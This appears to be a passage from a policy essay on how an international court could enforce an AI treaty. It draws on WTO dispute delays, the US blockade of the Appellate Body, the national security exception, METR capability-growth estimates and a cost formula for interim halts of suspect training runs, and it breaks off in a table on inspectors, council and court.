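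The WTO's *Resolving disputes* (2015) gives a lower figure of about 14 months for a panel and calls the system one of the fastest in the world. The two counts are compatible if the WTO counted from the panellists' appointment. Ram's average for 2010–14 is also about 14 months from that point to the day the parties received the report, but finding panellists beforehand and translating the report afterwards each add months.

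Panels most often blamed delays on the complexity of their cases. Others cited clashing schedules, because most panellists fit panel work around full-time jobs. Lester and Bacchus, a former Appellate Body member, recommend permanent panel chairs. They would also drop the second hearing and the stage at which the parties comment on a draft ruling. That stage takes about 48 days, and the parties mostly use it to correct typing errors and repeat arguments they have already lost. A court for an AI treaty could easily adopt all these changes.

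Even a case that met every deadline could take two months for consultations, 12 months for the panel and appeal, and 15 months for compliance, a total of 29 months before the complainant could retaliate. A dispute over American duties on South Korean washing machines took almost four years and four months to reach that point, in December 2017.

### Profit while the case runs

A government that loses a WTO case has to change its policy but doesn't have to pay for the harm it has already done. The United States missed its deadline to comply in the washing machine case, and in February 2019 arbitrators allowed South Korea to retaliate by up to about $85 million a year. At that rate, South Korea would have lost more than $360 million in the years before the deadline, and it had no right to recover that money.

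Brewster calls this a *de facto* escape clause. A government can break the rules for several years, comply at the last moment and suffer no formal penalty, so the threat of retaliation can't deter the breach. The delay also hinders settlement talks, because the accused government will want something in return for giving up a policy it could keep for years by litigating. Brewster thinks this helps explain why complainants win so often at the WTO, since many governments fight cases they expect to lose.

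In March 2002, for example, President George W. Bush imposed steel tariffs of up to 30 per cent. The Appellate Body confirmed in November 2003 that they were unlawful, and Bush lifted them in December as the European Union prepared to retaliate. The tariffs had protected American steelmakers for more than 20 months, and foreign steelmakers received no compensation for the sales they had lost.

Retaliation did end those tariffs, but how well it works depends on the complainant's size. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling. The United States claimed to have complied, based on a letter restating its old legal position. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by $21 million a year, far too little to change American law. If Brazil won a case against the United States or China under an AI treaty, it would need other governments to join in the penalty.

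Damages for past harm could fall heavily on poor countries, which have few trade lawyers and may break a rule by mistake. Brewster adds that governments, unlike companies, often don't mind damages that their successors will have to pay. The article proposes early orders instead. A panel would make a first assessment of the complaint, and if the complainant seemed likely to win, the accused government would have to suspend its policy or face retaliation while the case continued. The panel could set the amount of retaliation according to how strong the complaint looked.

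The WTO has never adopted this idea. Its remedies still follow a pattern that trade officials largely developed in the 1950s and 1960s from a handful of early cases, according to *Not So Member-driven After All* (Vidigal, 2025). Almost every later trade agreement has copied that pattern. An AI treaty that borrowed its disputes chapter from a trade agreement could end up with the same gap without anyone choosing it.

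### How the United States emptied the appeals body

A WTO ruling stands unless every WTO member objects, but any one of them can block an appointment to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals. The Obama administration used this power in 2016 to deny a second term to Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the body whose rulings it disliked. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. The body's members left as their four-year terms ran out, and on 10 December 2019 only one remained. An appeal needs three, so the body could take no new cases. The last member left in November 2020, and President Biden continued to block appointments.

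The main American complaint is that the Appellate Body invented obligations that governments had never accepted, although the rules forbid it from adding any. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on 24 November 2026, the United States recalled having listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

The best-known dispute is over "zeroing", a way of calculating whether a foreign company is dumping goods, meaning selling them abroad for less than at home. If a company sells one washing machine abroad for $10 below the home price and another for $10 above it, there is no dumping on average. American officials counted the second sale as zero instead of letting it offset the first, and so found $10 of dumping. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against this. The United States replied that no agreement prohibited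 it and that the anti-dumping agreement requires panels to accept any permissible reading. Its opponents pointed to the same agreement's requirement of a "fair comparison".

The United States also objected that appeals took longer than 90 days and that judges stayed on to finish cases after their terms had expired. Appeals did run past 90 days, and vacancies can't explain all of the delay, since the ten slow appeals in the table began before the blockade. Defenders of the Appellate Body answered that cases had grown larger and that replacing a judge halfway through would add to the delay.

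The United States had a reasonable legal grievance and no practical way to pursue it. WTO members can overrule the judges by adopting their own interpretation of an agreement, but this takes a three-quarters majority and they have never done it. The blockade was still out of proportion, because it stopped appeals on every subject and for every member. The other governments argue that it is also unlawful, since under the rules vacancies "shall be filled as they arise". That seems the natural reading, but the same rules require consensus for appointments. A member could bring a case about the vacancies, but if the United States lost, it could block the ruling by filing an appeal that no judges are in place to hear.

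### Appeals into the void

Members can't adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending. With nobody to hear it, the appeal stays pending indefinitely, and without adoption the complainant can't get permission to retaliate. Diplomats call this appealing "into the void". In November 2022 a panel ruled for the European Union against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. Indonesia's appeal in December stopped the case. The EU had changed its law in 2021 so that it could retaliate without WTO approval when an appeal blocks a ruling this way, which brought back some of the unilateral retaliation that the system was meant to end.

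Some members have recreated the right of appeal by using a WTO rule that lets any two members settle a dispute by arbitration. In the *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (2020), 19 founding participants, including China and the European Union, agreed to send appeals in disputes between themselves to arbitrators. The award binds both sides without a vote by the membership, and the winner can still seek permission to retaliate. Arbitrators issued the first award under the arrangement in December 2022.

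By September 2026 the arbitration scheme had 62 members accounting for 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026), and a pool of ten arbitrators. Japan and Britain have joined, but the United States has not. China and the EU can therefore get a final ruling against each other, but neither can get one against the United States unless Washington chooses not to appeal. States that want an AI court could likewise start one without a reluctant great power, but the court would have no authority over that power's laboratories.

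In November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, made the group's 102nd proposal to fill the vacancies, and the United States blocked it again. Governments have been discussing wider reform since 2022. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) reports that they have moved closer to agreement only on helping developing countries use the system, and that a ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March produced no meaningful outcome. One idea under discussion is to make panel rulings final, which would end appeals into the void but leave nobody to correct a panel's mistakes.

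At the same November meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent imposed under Section 301. The United States objected, as it may do once. Brazil can get its panel by asking again, but if it wins, an American appeal would stop the ruling from taking effect. The United States had agreed to give up its power to act alone in exchange for firm deadlines, but it has kept that power, and Brazil can no longer be sure of a final ruling.

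### China's complaint about chip export controls

The WTO case most closely related to AI concerns the chips used to train it. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking machinery. China requested WTO consultations on 12 December (case DS615). Its commerce ministry said the controls "threatened the stability of the global industrial supply chains", according to Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*.

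The Office of the US Trade Representative lists China's claims in *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*. The most important rely on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which broadly forbids export bans and requires a member to treat all other members alike. On their face, the controls conflicted with both rules, because they blocked exports and singled out China. The other claims concern investment, patents, services, and how trade rules are published and administered.

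The United States relies on the GATT's security exception. Taiwan, which has its own seat at the WTO, asked to join the consultations because its companies earned 26 per cent of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021. In its reply, published by USTR, the United States reserved its position that national security is not a matter for WTO dispute settlement.

China could have requested a panel from February 2023. USTR lists the case as pending, with no documents after that month. China has not explained why it did not proceed, but it had little to gain, since the United States could have blocked any adverse ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. China also restricts exports of minerals that chipmakers need, and it may not have wanted a ruling that others could cite against it. The United States has meanwhile changed its chip controls several times without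 any judge deciding whether they were lawful.

### Who decides what national security requires

The GATT's security exception lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in listed situations. These include trade in nuclear materials, trade in arms or other goods that supply a military, and action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The dispute is about whether the words "it considers" let the state decide for itself whether the whole exception applies, or only whether its action is necessary.

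A panel first ruled on the security exception in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was stopping Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia invoked the exception and argued that the panel could not review its use. The panel disagreed and held that judges can decide whether a war or emergency exists. The state then chooses how to protect itself, but it must act in good faith, explain what security interest is at stake, and take measures that could plausibly protect that interest. The panel found that relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 were an emergency and that Russia had met the other conditions. Russia therefore won the case, and neither side appealed.

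The United States took part as a third party and argued that the exception is entirely "self-judging", meaning that once a state invokes it, a panel can only record the fact. The panel answered that the list of situations would then have no purpose, since a state could declare an emergency over anything. Washington regards the list as guidance for governments rather than a test for judges to apply. The panel's reading fits the text better, but the American argument is more persuasive as a prediction of how a great power will behave when a trade panel rejects its claim to be in danger.

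On 9 December 2022, three days before China filed its complaint about US export controls on chips, WTO panels ruled that President Trump's 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium did not fall under the national security exception, because there was no war or comparable emergency. The United States rejected the rulings, kept the tariffs and, in January 2023, appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case.

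The chip controls would be easier to defend than the steel tariffs. Washington justified them by pointing to the use of advanced chips in Chinese weapons, and the exception covers goods that supply a military even indirectly. A panel that followed the 2019 approach might well rule for the United States, which would then have lost little by accepting review. But an AI treaty with a self-judging exception would be almost useless, because a government could describe nearly any large training run as a matter of national security. Judges can at least interpret the military opt-out in the law of the sea.

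Trade law could also make an AI treaty harder to enforce. In the early 2000s Mexico accused the United States of breaking the North American trade agreement over sugar, and of stalling the case by refusing to appoint panellists. Mexico responded by taxing soft drinks made with sweeteners other than sugar, which hit American corn syrup. The United States challenged the tax at the WTO and won in 2006, when the Appellate Body held that WTO rules do not excuse a measure just because it is meant to make another country obey a separate treaty. A state that cut off chip exports to punish a breach of an AI treaty could lose on the same grounds, unless the two countries had agreed in that treaty to permit such a ban or the state persuaded a panel that the security exception applied.

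## What a late ruling on AI risk would cost

An AI programme would keep changing while the judges considered it, so a late ruling could come after a dangerous model already existed. In a slow trade case, exporters lose sales, but the goods in dispute, such as washing machines, stay much the same. Halting the AI programme until the ruling would reduce the danger, but would be costly if the accusation turned out to be false.

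### How much AI changes during a case

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It gives the same tasks to a model and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this "time horizon" measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work unaided.

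METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/3.6) during a delay of d months.

| Length of delay | Growth in the length of task |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 times |
| 90 days | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 10 times |

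The best public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, or about three and a half working days. If the trend continued, that limit would reach two working weeks after six months and almost seven working weeks after a year.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. With an error of 10 per cent, time horizons would grow by a factor of between 8 and 13 over a year. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of more than two, but that matters less here because the growth during a delay depends only on the doubling time.

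Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that real work is much messier than tasks a computer can mark. Naam compares the benchmark trend with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their internal AI use. At an 80 per cent success rate, the trend implies tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures show and 41 times as long as Google's. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, real work would be about 18 months behind the benchmarks, but growth during a delay would be the same. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October. If that continues, the table overstates what a court would miss.

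Some of METR's own results suggest the same thing. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

AI seems to be speeding up AI research. METR examined this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises the result as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. A court would need to see such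 evidence and might still struggle with it, since METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Gregory Lewis argues in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026) that benchmarks can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another, since a small rise in score may bring a huge change in what a model can do, or almost none. So if the length of task a model can complete grows tenfold in a year, the risk doesn't necessarily grow tenfold.

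A treaty in force would also slow the trend. It would limit the size of training runs, and a violator would have to hide its chips and do without much of the research that other laboratories now publish. But limits on computation alone would not stop progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After a year-long dispute, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP might produce a model that would have needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the case began. This is one reason MIRI's drafts restrict research as well as training.

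### A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but wants a speed limit. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes that a company that has trained a much more capable model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait. At METR's rate, the length of task that AI models can complete would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in 60 to 90 days.

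Such a rule would help a court because the wait would start automatically. The Law of the Sea Tribunal usually takes about five weeks to issue an interim order, so judges working at that speed could decide whether to extend the wait before it ran out. The rule would not help against a secret project, because its owner would not have declared the model.

Forecasters disagree about whether the proposed wait is long enough. Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*) estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. The delay is presumably longer than 60 days because the wait applies to each new model.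 Gould and Bostock still consider it small, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates use forecasting models from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so agreement between them is weak evidence.

Lifland also estimates that putting off a large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. An interim order that stopped one run but left the laboratory free to prepare the next would therefore achieve very little. To achieve more, the order would also have to cover the laboratory's use of its existing models for AI research.

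Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares this to slowing a car very slightly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. But even a short wait gives testers some time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests starting at ten days and perhaps rising to 90, because some problems take longer to appear, such as those on long tasks or when many copies of a model work together. Judges would face the same difficulty, because METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and an order made within days would have to rely on older tests.

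### When a halt is worth ordering

Suppose a government asks the court to halt a rival's project before anyone knows whether the accusation is true. Let p be the probability that the breach is real, and h the chance each month that a real breach causes irreversible harm. L is the size of that harm, and C is the cost of each month of wrongful pause. Letting the project continue for a month costs phL on average. Halting it costs (1 − p)C, since the pause is wrongful only if there was no breach. A halt is therefore worth ordering when

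phL > (1 − p)C

which is the same as saying that p must exceed C/(C + hL).

National courts have used similar reasoning. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner proposed almost the same formula for preliminary injunctions, the interim orders of American courts. The judge multiplies the harm of refusing the order by the applicant's chance of winning, and compares the result with the harm of granting it multiplied by the applicant's chance of losing. One of Posner's colleagues dissented, arguing that the judgement should be flexible and not follow a formula. The World Court's conditions for an interim order, such as a plausible right and an imminent risk of irreparable harm, roughly correspond to p, h and L, but none corresponds to C.

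If C is 1, every other harm is measured in months of wrongful pause, so an L of 1,000 means harm as bad as 83 years of wrongful pause. The table shows how probable a breach must be for a halt to be worthwhile. All the inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the true values.

| Monthly chance of harm, h | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 9% | 0.01% |

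Two judges could agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to order a halt. Suppose both thought there was a 30 per cent chance of a breach and both took L as 1,000. A judge who put h at 0.01 would have a threshold of 9 per cent and would halt the project, while a judge who put h at 0.001 would have a threshold of 50 per cent and would not. The usual legal standard, that a breach is more likely than not, fits only cases where the threshold is 50 per cent. Where it is 9 per cent, a judge who applied that standard would refuse many halts that were worth ordering.

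### A fast order and a slower judgment

If p is 0.3, h is 0.01 and L is 1,000, each month without a halt costs 3 on average, and each month of an obeyed halt costs 0.7. If the judges take six months to decide the case, waiting costs 18 without a halt and 4.2 with a halt that begins at once.

An interim order that took a month to arrive would raise the total from 4.2 to 6.5, and one that took three months would raise it to 11.1. The date of the final judgment matters much less once a halt is in place. A two-year trial with a halt after the first week would bring the total to about 17, slightly less than a six-month trial with no halt. The court therefore has to issue the interim order quickly but can take longer over the judgment.

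These figures hold only if the danger stays constant during the case, and it might grow. If h rose in step with METR's time horizon, the loss from six months without a halt would be about 34, with almost 9 of that in the sixth month, compared with just over 3 in the first. That is probably too pessimistic, because the length of the tasks an AI can complete is a poor guide to danger and a treaty would slow the trend. But it does suggest that a court that twice postponed its decision by a month would take a larger risk the second time.

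Monthly averages also don't show how quickly some breaches would finish. A violator with about 1,900 chips could train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in six days. A halt ordered on day seven would come too late to stop the training, but it could still keep the laboratory from using the model.

### When the possible harm is enormous

If L is 1,000,000 and h is 0.01, a halt is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach exceeds one in 10,000. People who fear human extinction would probably set L even higher. Almost any accusation, even an anonymous letter, would then justify a halt, and no judge could tell whether the chance of a breach was one in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

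MIRI's drafters accept something close to this conclusion. *An International Agreement* would require operators to switch off AI hardware whenever the technical body thought its checks could not adequately rule out forbidden uses of the chips. The body would not need to accuse anyone of a violation. This is reasonable if the drafters are right about the danger, but a government that thought extinction very unlikely would see it as a licence for the body to shut down its data centres.

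A wrongful pause could also do enormous harm. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Suppose each month that a lawful project was halted added a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe elsewhere, also of size 1,000,000. Even that small danger would raise C from 1 to 101 and the threshold from 0.01 to about 1 per cent. A treaty open to every country would remove some of the danger, but probably not all of it, because some governments would stay outside and others would cheat.

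Delay would also postpone AI's benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes of a father who died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right, a worldwide pause could lead to many deaths that earlier cures would have prevented. Stopping one project would normally lead to far fewer, since other laboratories would continue similar work, so judges should not use the harm from a general pause as the value of C for a single project.

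### False complaints

A court that ordered a halt on a 9 per cent suspicion would tempt governments to accuse their competitors falsely, because writing a complaint would take very little effort compared with the advantage a halt could bring. If a rival's models kept improving at the rate METR reports, the length of task they could complete would grow by a factor of 1.8 during a 90-day halt, while the halted laboratory made no progress.

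False complaints would also make true ones less useful. Suppose 30 per cent of honest complaints are correct, and the judges can't tell honest from malicious ones. If governments file two malicious complaints for every honest one, the chance that any given complaint is correct falls to 10 per cent, which is just enough to justify a halt. With three, it falls to 7.5 per cent, and the judges would do better to refuse every request, including those about real breaches.

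An accuser might have to pay part of the cost of a mistake. American courts normally require a party seeking a preliminary injunction to post security, from which the other side can recover its losses if the injunction proves wrongful. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its Executive Council consider charging a government for a challenge inspection if the request was abusive. Such payments would discourage careless accusations, but a poor country might be unable to afford them, and a rich one might willingly pay for several months' advantage in AI.

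The treaty could also require the accuser to pause its own comparable projects for as long as the halt lasts. The accuser would then gain no advantage over the accused, though it could still ask an ally with no large AI projects to file the complaint.

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection for chemical weapons, which suggests that governments may be too reluctant to accuse each other. But a challenge inspection would not have stopped the accused state's work for months, so competitors had much less reason to request one in bad faith.

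### Orders that a violator ignores

In the worked example, six months of waiting would cause a loss of 18, and an order that nobody obeys would not reduce it. If only honest governments obey, the total rises to 22.2, because the order stops lawful projects, adding a loss of 4.2, while the dangerous ones continue. Unless at least 23 per cent of violators comply, the court would do better to order nothing.

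Obedience could easily fall below that level, because the government that expects to gain most from a forbidden project has the strongest reason to continue it. A refusal to halt would be some evidence of a breach. If 90 per cent of violators and half of honest governments would refuse, a refusal should raise the estimated probability of a breach from 30 to about 44 per cent. That might persuade other states to join sanctions, but it could also lead a frightened rival to attack.

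Some technical measures would depend less on goodwill. *An International Agreement* mentions chips that its council could disable remotely if the council could not verify compliance. Developers could not easily ignore such a halt, but it would work only on chips with this feature, and a secret cluster would probably use chips without it.

### What a court gains by waiting

A slower judgment may be more accurate. Suppose judges are wrong 20 per cent of the time when they rule after one month and 5 per cent of the time when they rule after six. Suppose also that a mistake lasts a year, during which a real breach continues or a lawful project stays shut. If the inputs are the same as before and everyone obeys the orders, the average costs would be as follows.

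| | Judgment after 1 month | Judgment after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Halt during the case | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| No halt during the case | 11.9 | 20.2 |

If a halt is in place, the extra five months are worthwhile because they prevent mistakes that would do more harm than the pause, but without a halt the delay does much more harm than good. The error rates are invented, and in a real case more time might not bring better evidence. Syria never let the team that assigned blame for the Douma attack visit the town, and while the team was still working, Syria reported that the gas cylinders had been destroyed. Waiting helps when documents and test results are on their way, but it does harm when the accused state is deleting records.

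Time may also calm the governments involved. In 1913 and 1914 William Jennings Bryan, the US Secretary of State, signed treaties with about 30 countries. Any dispute that diplomats couldn't settle would go to a five-person commission, which normally had a year to report, and neither side could go to war before it did. Afterwards both were free to do as they liked. Bryan hoped that few governments would still want to fight after a year of investigation.

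That hope has almost never been tested. Germany never signed such a treaty, and the commissions had no part in the crises that brought the United States into the First World War. Chile and the United States did use their commission in the early 1990s, to settle the compensation for the 1976 murder of the Chilean exile Orlando Letelier and a colleague in Washington. But little anger remained by then, because Chile had a new government that wanted to end the dispute.

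Bryan's first treaty, with El Salvador, also barred each country from expanding its military programme while the commission worked, unless a third power threatened it. Most of the later treaties left this rule out. An AI treaty would need a similar halt, because without one the accused state might end a year's cooling-off period with far more capable models than it had at the start. Its rival would see its own position weaken each month, and Fearon expects a state in that situation to attack early.

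The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a more general case for waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a dam is worth 10, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth nothing or 18. The valley is worth 9 on average, so building at once looks slightly better than never building. But if the government can wait a year at a cost of 1 and learn what the valley is worth, it can build the dam if the valley is worth nothing and keep the valley if it is worth 18. Waiting is then worth 13 on average, after subtracting its cost. The gain comes from delaying an irreversible choice until more information arrives.

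A short halt is like leaving the valley alone, because the laboratory can restart its work later. But nobody can undo a catastrophe, or recall a model after people have copied it across the internet. The halt formula reflects this difference, since it counts the losses from a halt one month at a time and the judges can lift the halt when they learn more. The comparison with the valley gets weaker as the halt gets longer, because researchers leave, patients die waiting for treatments, and a competitor outside the treaty may take a lead that the halted project never makes up.

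Arrow and Fisher's argument also counts against drastic remedies early in a case. Under MIRI's drafts, once the council finds a breach, it can require a state to give up AI hardware. If a court ordered a cluster destroyed after three months, it could not restore the chips if records arriving in the sixth month cleared the project. Sealing the building would stop the work just as well, and the judges could still reverse the order.

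## How a court for an AI treaty could be designed

An AI court would have to halt a suspect project within days, protect the secrets of both sides, and reach a judgment that other states would act on. No existing international court does all of this. The treaty would have to give the court its powers from the start, because a government is unlikely to agree to them once someone has accused it.

### Jurisdiction and national security

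The treaty could make the court's jurisdiction compulsory for every member, or let each member opt in. An opt-in rule would attract more signatures, but the governments most likely to cheat would probably not accept the court's jurisdiction. A compromise would make inspections, orders to preserve evidence and short pauses compulsory, and let members opt out of final judgments. The early orders matter most because a pause in the first week prevents more harm than a quick verdict. Governments may also find them easier to accept.

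A member could still try to avoid a case by leaving the treaty. Since the *Nottebohm* case of 1953, the World Court has held that a state can't end a case by withdrawing its consent after the case has begun. MIRI's book draft requires 12 months' notice to leave, so a government that tried to withdraw just before an expected accusation would still be bound by the treaty for a year.

Governments will also want an exception for national security. If each state could judge for itself when the exception applied, it could exempt almost any large training run. A better exception would protect information but not activities. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, members may not keep nerve gas for security reasons, but they may cover unrelated equipment during an inspection. An army could likewise hide what its model was for while showing how much computing had gone into it. Even this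 figure would reveal something, and a defence ministry might object to that, but its rival would have to reveal the same information.

### Whether great powers would consent

All this assumes that the United States and China would join, which there are good reasons to doubt. The United States disabled the WTO's appeals body when it disliked the rulings. MacCarthy and Schonander describe an earlier case where both countries announced restraint on the use of AI. Each had decided on it for its own reasons, and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that American policy has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

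But both countries accepted compulsory trade rulings and challenge inspections for chemical weapons because the same rules bound their rivals. China is also open to AI institutions in principle. In July 2025 it became the first major power to formally propose one, according to Völkerrechtsblog, though the organisation that followed is not known to limit AI training.

Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Whether restraint is rational depends partly on how soon cheating is caught. Suppose a month of mutual restraint is worth 1 to each state, and a month of successful cheating is worth 3 to the state that cheats. Once the other side can prove the breach, the deal collapses and both get nothing. Over two years restraint is worth 24, so cheating is the better choice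 only if it goes unproven for more than eight months. A court would therefore make the treaty worth keeping if it could establish a breach in three months, but not if it took two years. This calculation doesn't apply to a state that expects to gain a decisive advantage before anyone can respond, and no court could make restraint attractive to that state.

A narrower treaty might be easier to sign. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, proposes binding rules only for loss of control and for biological, cyber or military misuse. The rules would cover models that are trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and are far more capable than earlier models. Stauffacher thinks rivals could agree on rules about what a system can do, because the rules would apply equally to American, Chinese, European and open models. Stauffacher also thinks most other countries would join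 only if the treaty gave them access to the technology. But judges would have to assess a model's abilities, which is much harder than counting operations.

Political pressure could change the outlook. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that technology executives' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Until the great powers respond, other states could found a court among themselves. If the founders included the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, the court would have some influence over the chip supply. It would have none over an American or Chinese laboratory that already had enough chips. The most likely first step for the United States and China is something well short of a full court.

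### Who may complain

The World Court let The Gambia sue Myanmar even though The Gambia itself had not been harmed, and an AI treaty could give every member the same right. But governments may not use it, just as they have never requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The inspectorate should therefore be able to bring cases too. In the European Union, the Commission regularly takes member states to court, while only a handful of cases between member states have reached judgment in seven decades. An inspectorate might pursue weak countries and leave strong ones alone, which is a reason to let states sue as well.

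If the court or the inspectors halt a company's work, the company should be able to challenge the order, as mining companies can challenge the International Seabed Authority. It shouldn't be able to accuse a competitor, because the temptation to make false accusations would be too great.

In the *Monetary Gold* case of 1954, the World Court declined to decide who should receive a quantity of gold because it would first have had to judge the conduct of Albania, which had not agreed to take part. If a company from a member state trained a forbidden model in a data centre in a non-member country, the company's government could similarly argue that the court can't rule without judging that country. The treaty could avoid this problem by giving each member a separate duty to stop its own companies from training forbidden models anywhere.

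### How independent the judges should be

Posner and Yoo (2005), in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, argue that tribunals work best when they depend on the states in dispute. States appoint the members of a dependent tribunal for one dispute, and don't use those members again if they dislike the result. Judges on an independent court have fixed terms and protected salaries, and the court has compulsory jurisdiction. Posner and Yoo think these judges may follow moral ideals or the interests of other states, which will make governments reluctant to use the court. They compared six international systems and found that greater independence did not improve performance and may have hindered it.

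Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, reply that the evidence links independence with effectiveness. In Posner and Yoo's own table, the three tribunals that scored highest on effectiveness also scored highest on independence: the European Union's Court of Justice, the European Court of Human Rights and the WTO's Appellate Body. Posner and Yoo treat the two European courts as exceptions that succeeded because of Europe's political and economic unity. Helfer and Slaughter also object that the sample has too few tribunals that private parties can petition, even though such access gives a ruling supporters inside the losing country.

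Helfer and Slaughter think states create independent tribunals to make their promises believable. If a neutral judge is likely to detect and declare a breach, other states have more reason to trust the promise. Governments can still restrain the judges through selection and jurisdiction rules, political pressure, and the judges' own professional norms. Helfer and Slaughter call this arrangement "constrained independence".

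The two articles partly concern different kinds of treaty. Posner and Yoo's argument suits a treaty between two states that want to settle a boundary, while Helfer and Slaughter's suits one with many members that protects something they all share. An AI treaty would resemble both, because its success would depend on two rivals but its failure could harm everyone. Events since 2005 don't settle which argument is right. The United States disabled the Appellate Body because it could not control it, as Posner and Yoo might have expected, but governments had mostly obeyed its rulings for more than two decades before that.

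States can take weeks to appoint arbitrators, and a training run at the treaty's limit can finish in six days. At least the judges who issue interim orders must therefore be in office before the dispute begins, which also helps keep them independent of the states involved.

### Appointments, recusal and technical advice

The World Court's elections are a good model for appointing judges. A candidate needs an absolute majority in both the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, and no state has a veto. Britain lost its seat under these rules in 2017, and Russia lost its seat in 2023. Judges whose terms have ended stay until they are replaced, so a government can't empty the court by obstructing elections. Under *Article III* of MIRI's book draft, a conference in which each state has one vote elects the council and adopts the budget. The conference could also elect the judges, for a single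 term of perhaps nine years, so that no judge would have to please a government to be reappointed.

World Court judges may sit in cases involving their own countries, and a state with no judge on the bench may appoint one for the case. Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found in 2005 that these judges sided with their own country about 90 per cent of the time. An AI court should exclude both sides' nationals from the small panel that issues interim orders, where a single vote could decide the result. Each side might keep one judge on the full bench, since their votes would usually cancel out and a government may trust a closed hearing more if one of its nationals is present. Neither judge should see the other side's intelligence.

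Few judges could understand a training log, so two or three technical assessors should sit with them without a vote. Most people with the right skills have worked for AI companies, and the court would have to exclude anyone with recent ties to either side. Assessors could also decide the case in practice. Two dissenting judges in the pulp mills case criticised the World Court's habit of consulting experts privately, because the parties can't answer advice they never see. An AI court should require its assessors to put their advice in writing and let both sides respond.

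### Inspectors, council and court

| Body | What it would decide | What it would leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | What equipment is at a site and what it has computed | Whether this breaks the treaty |
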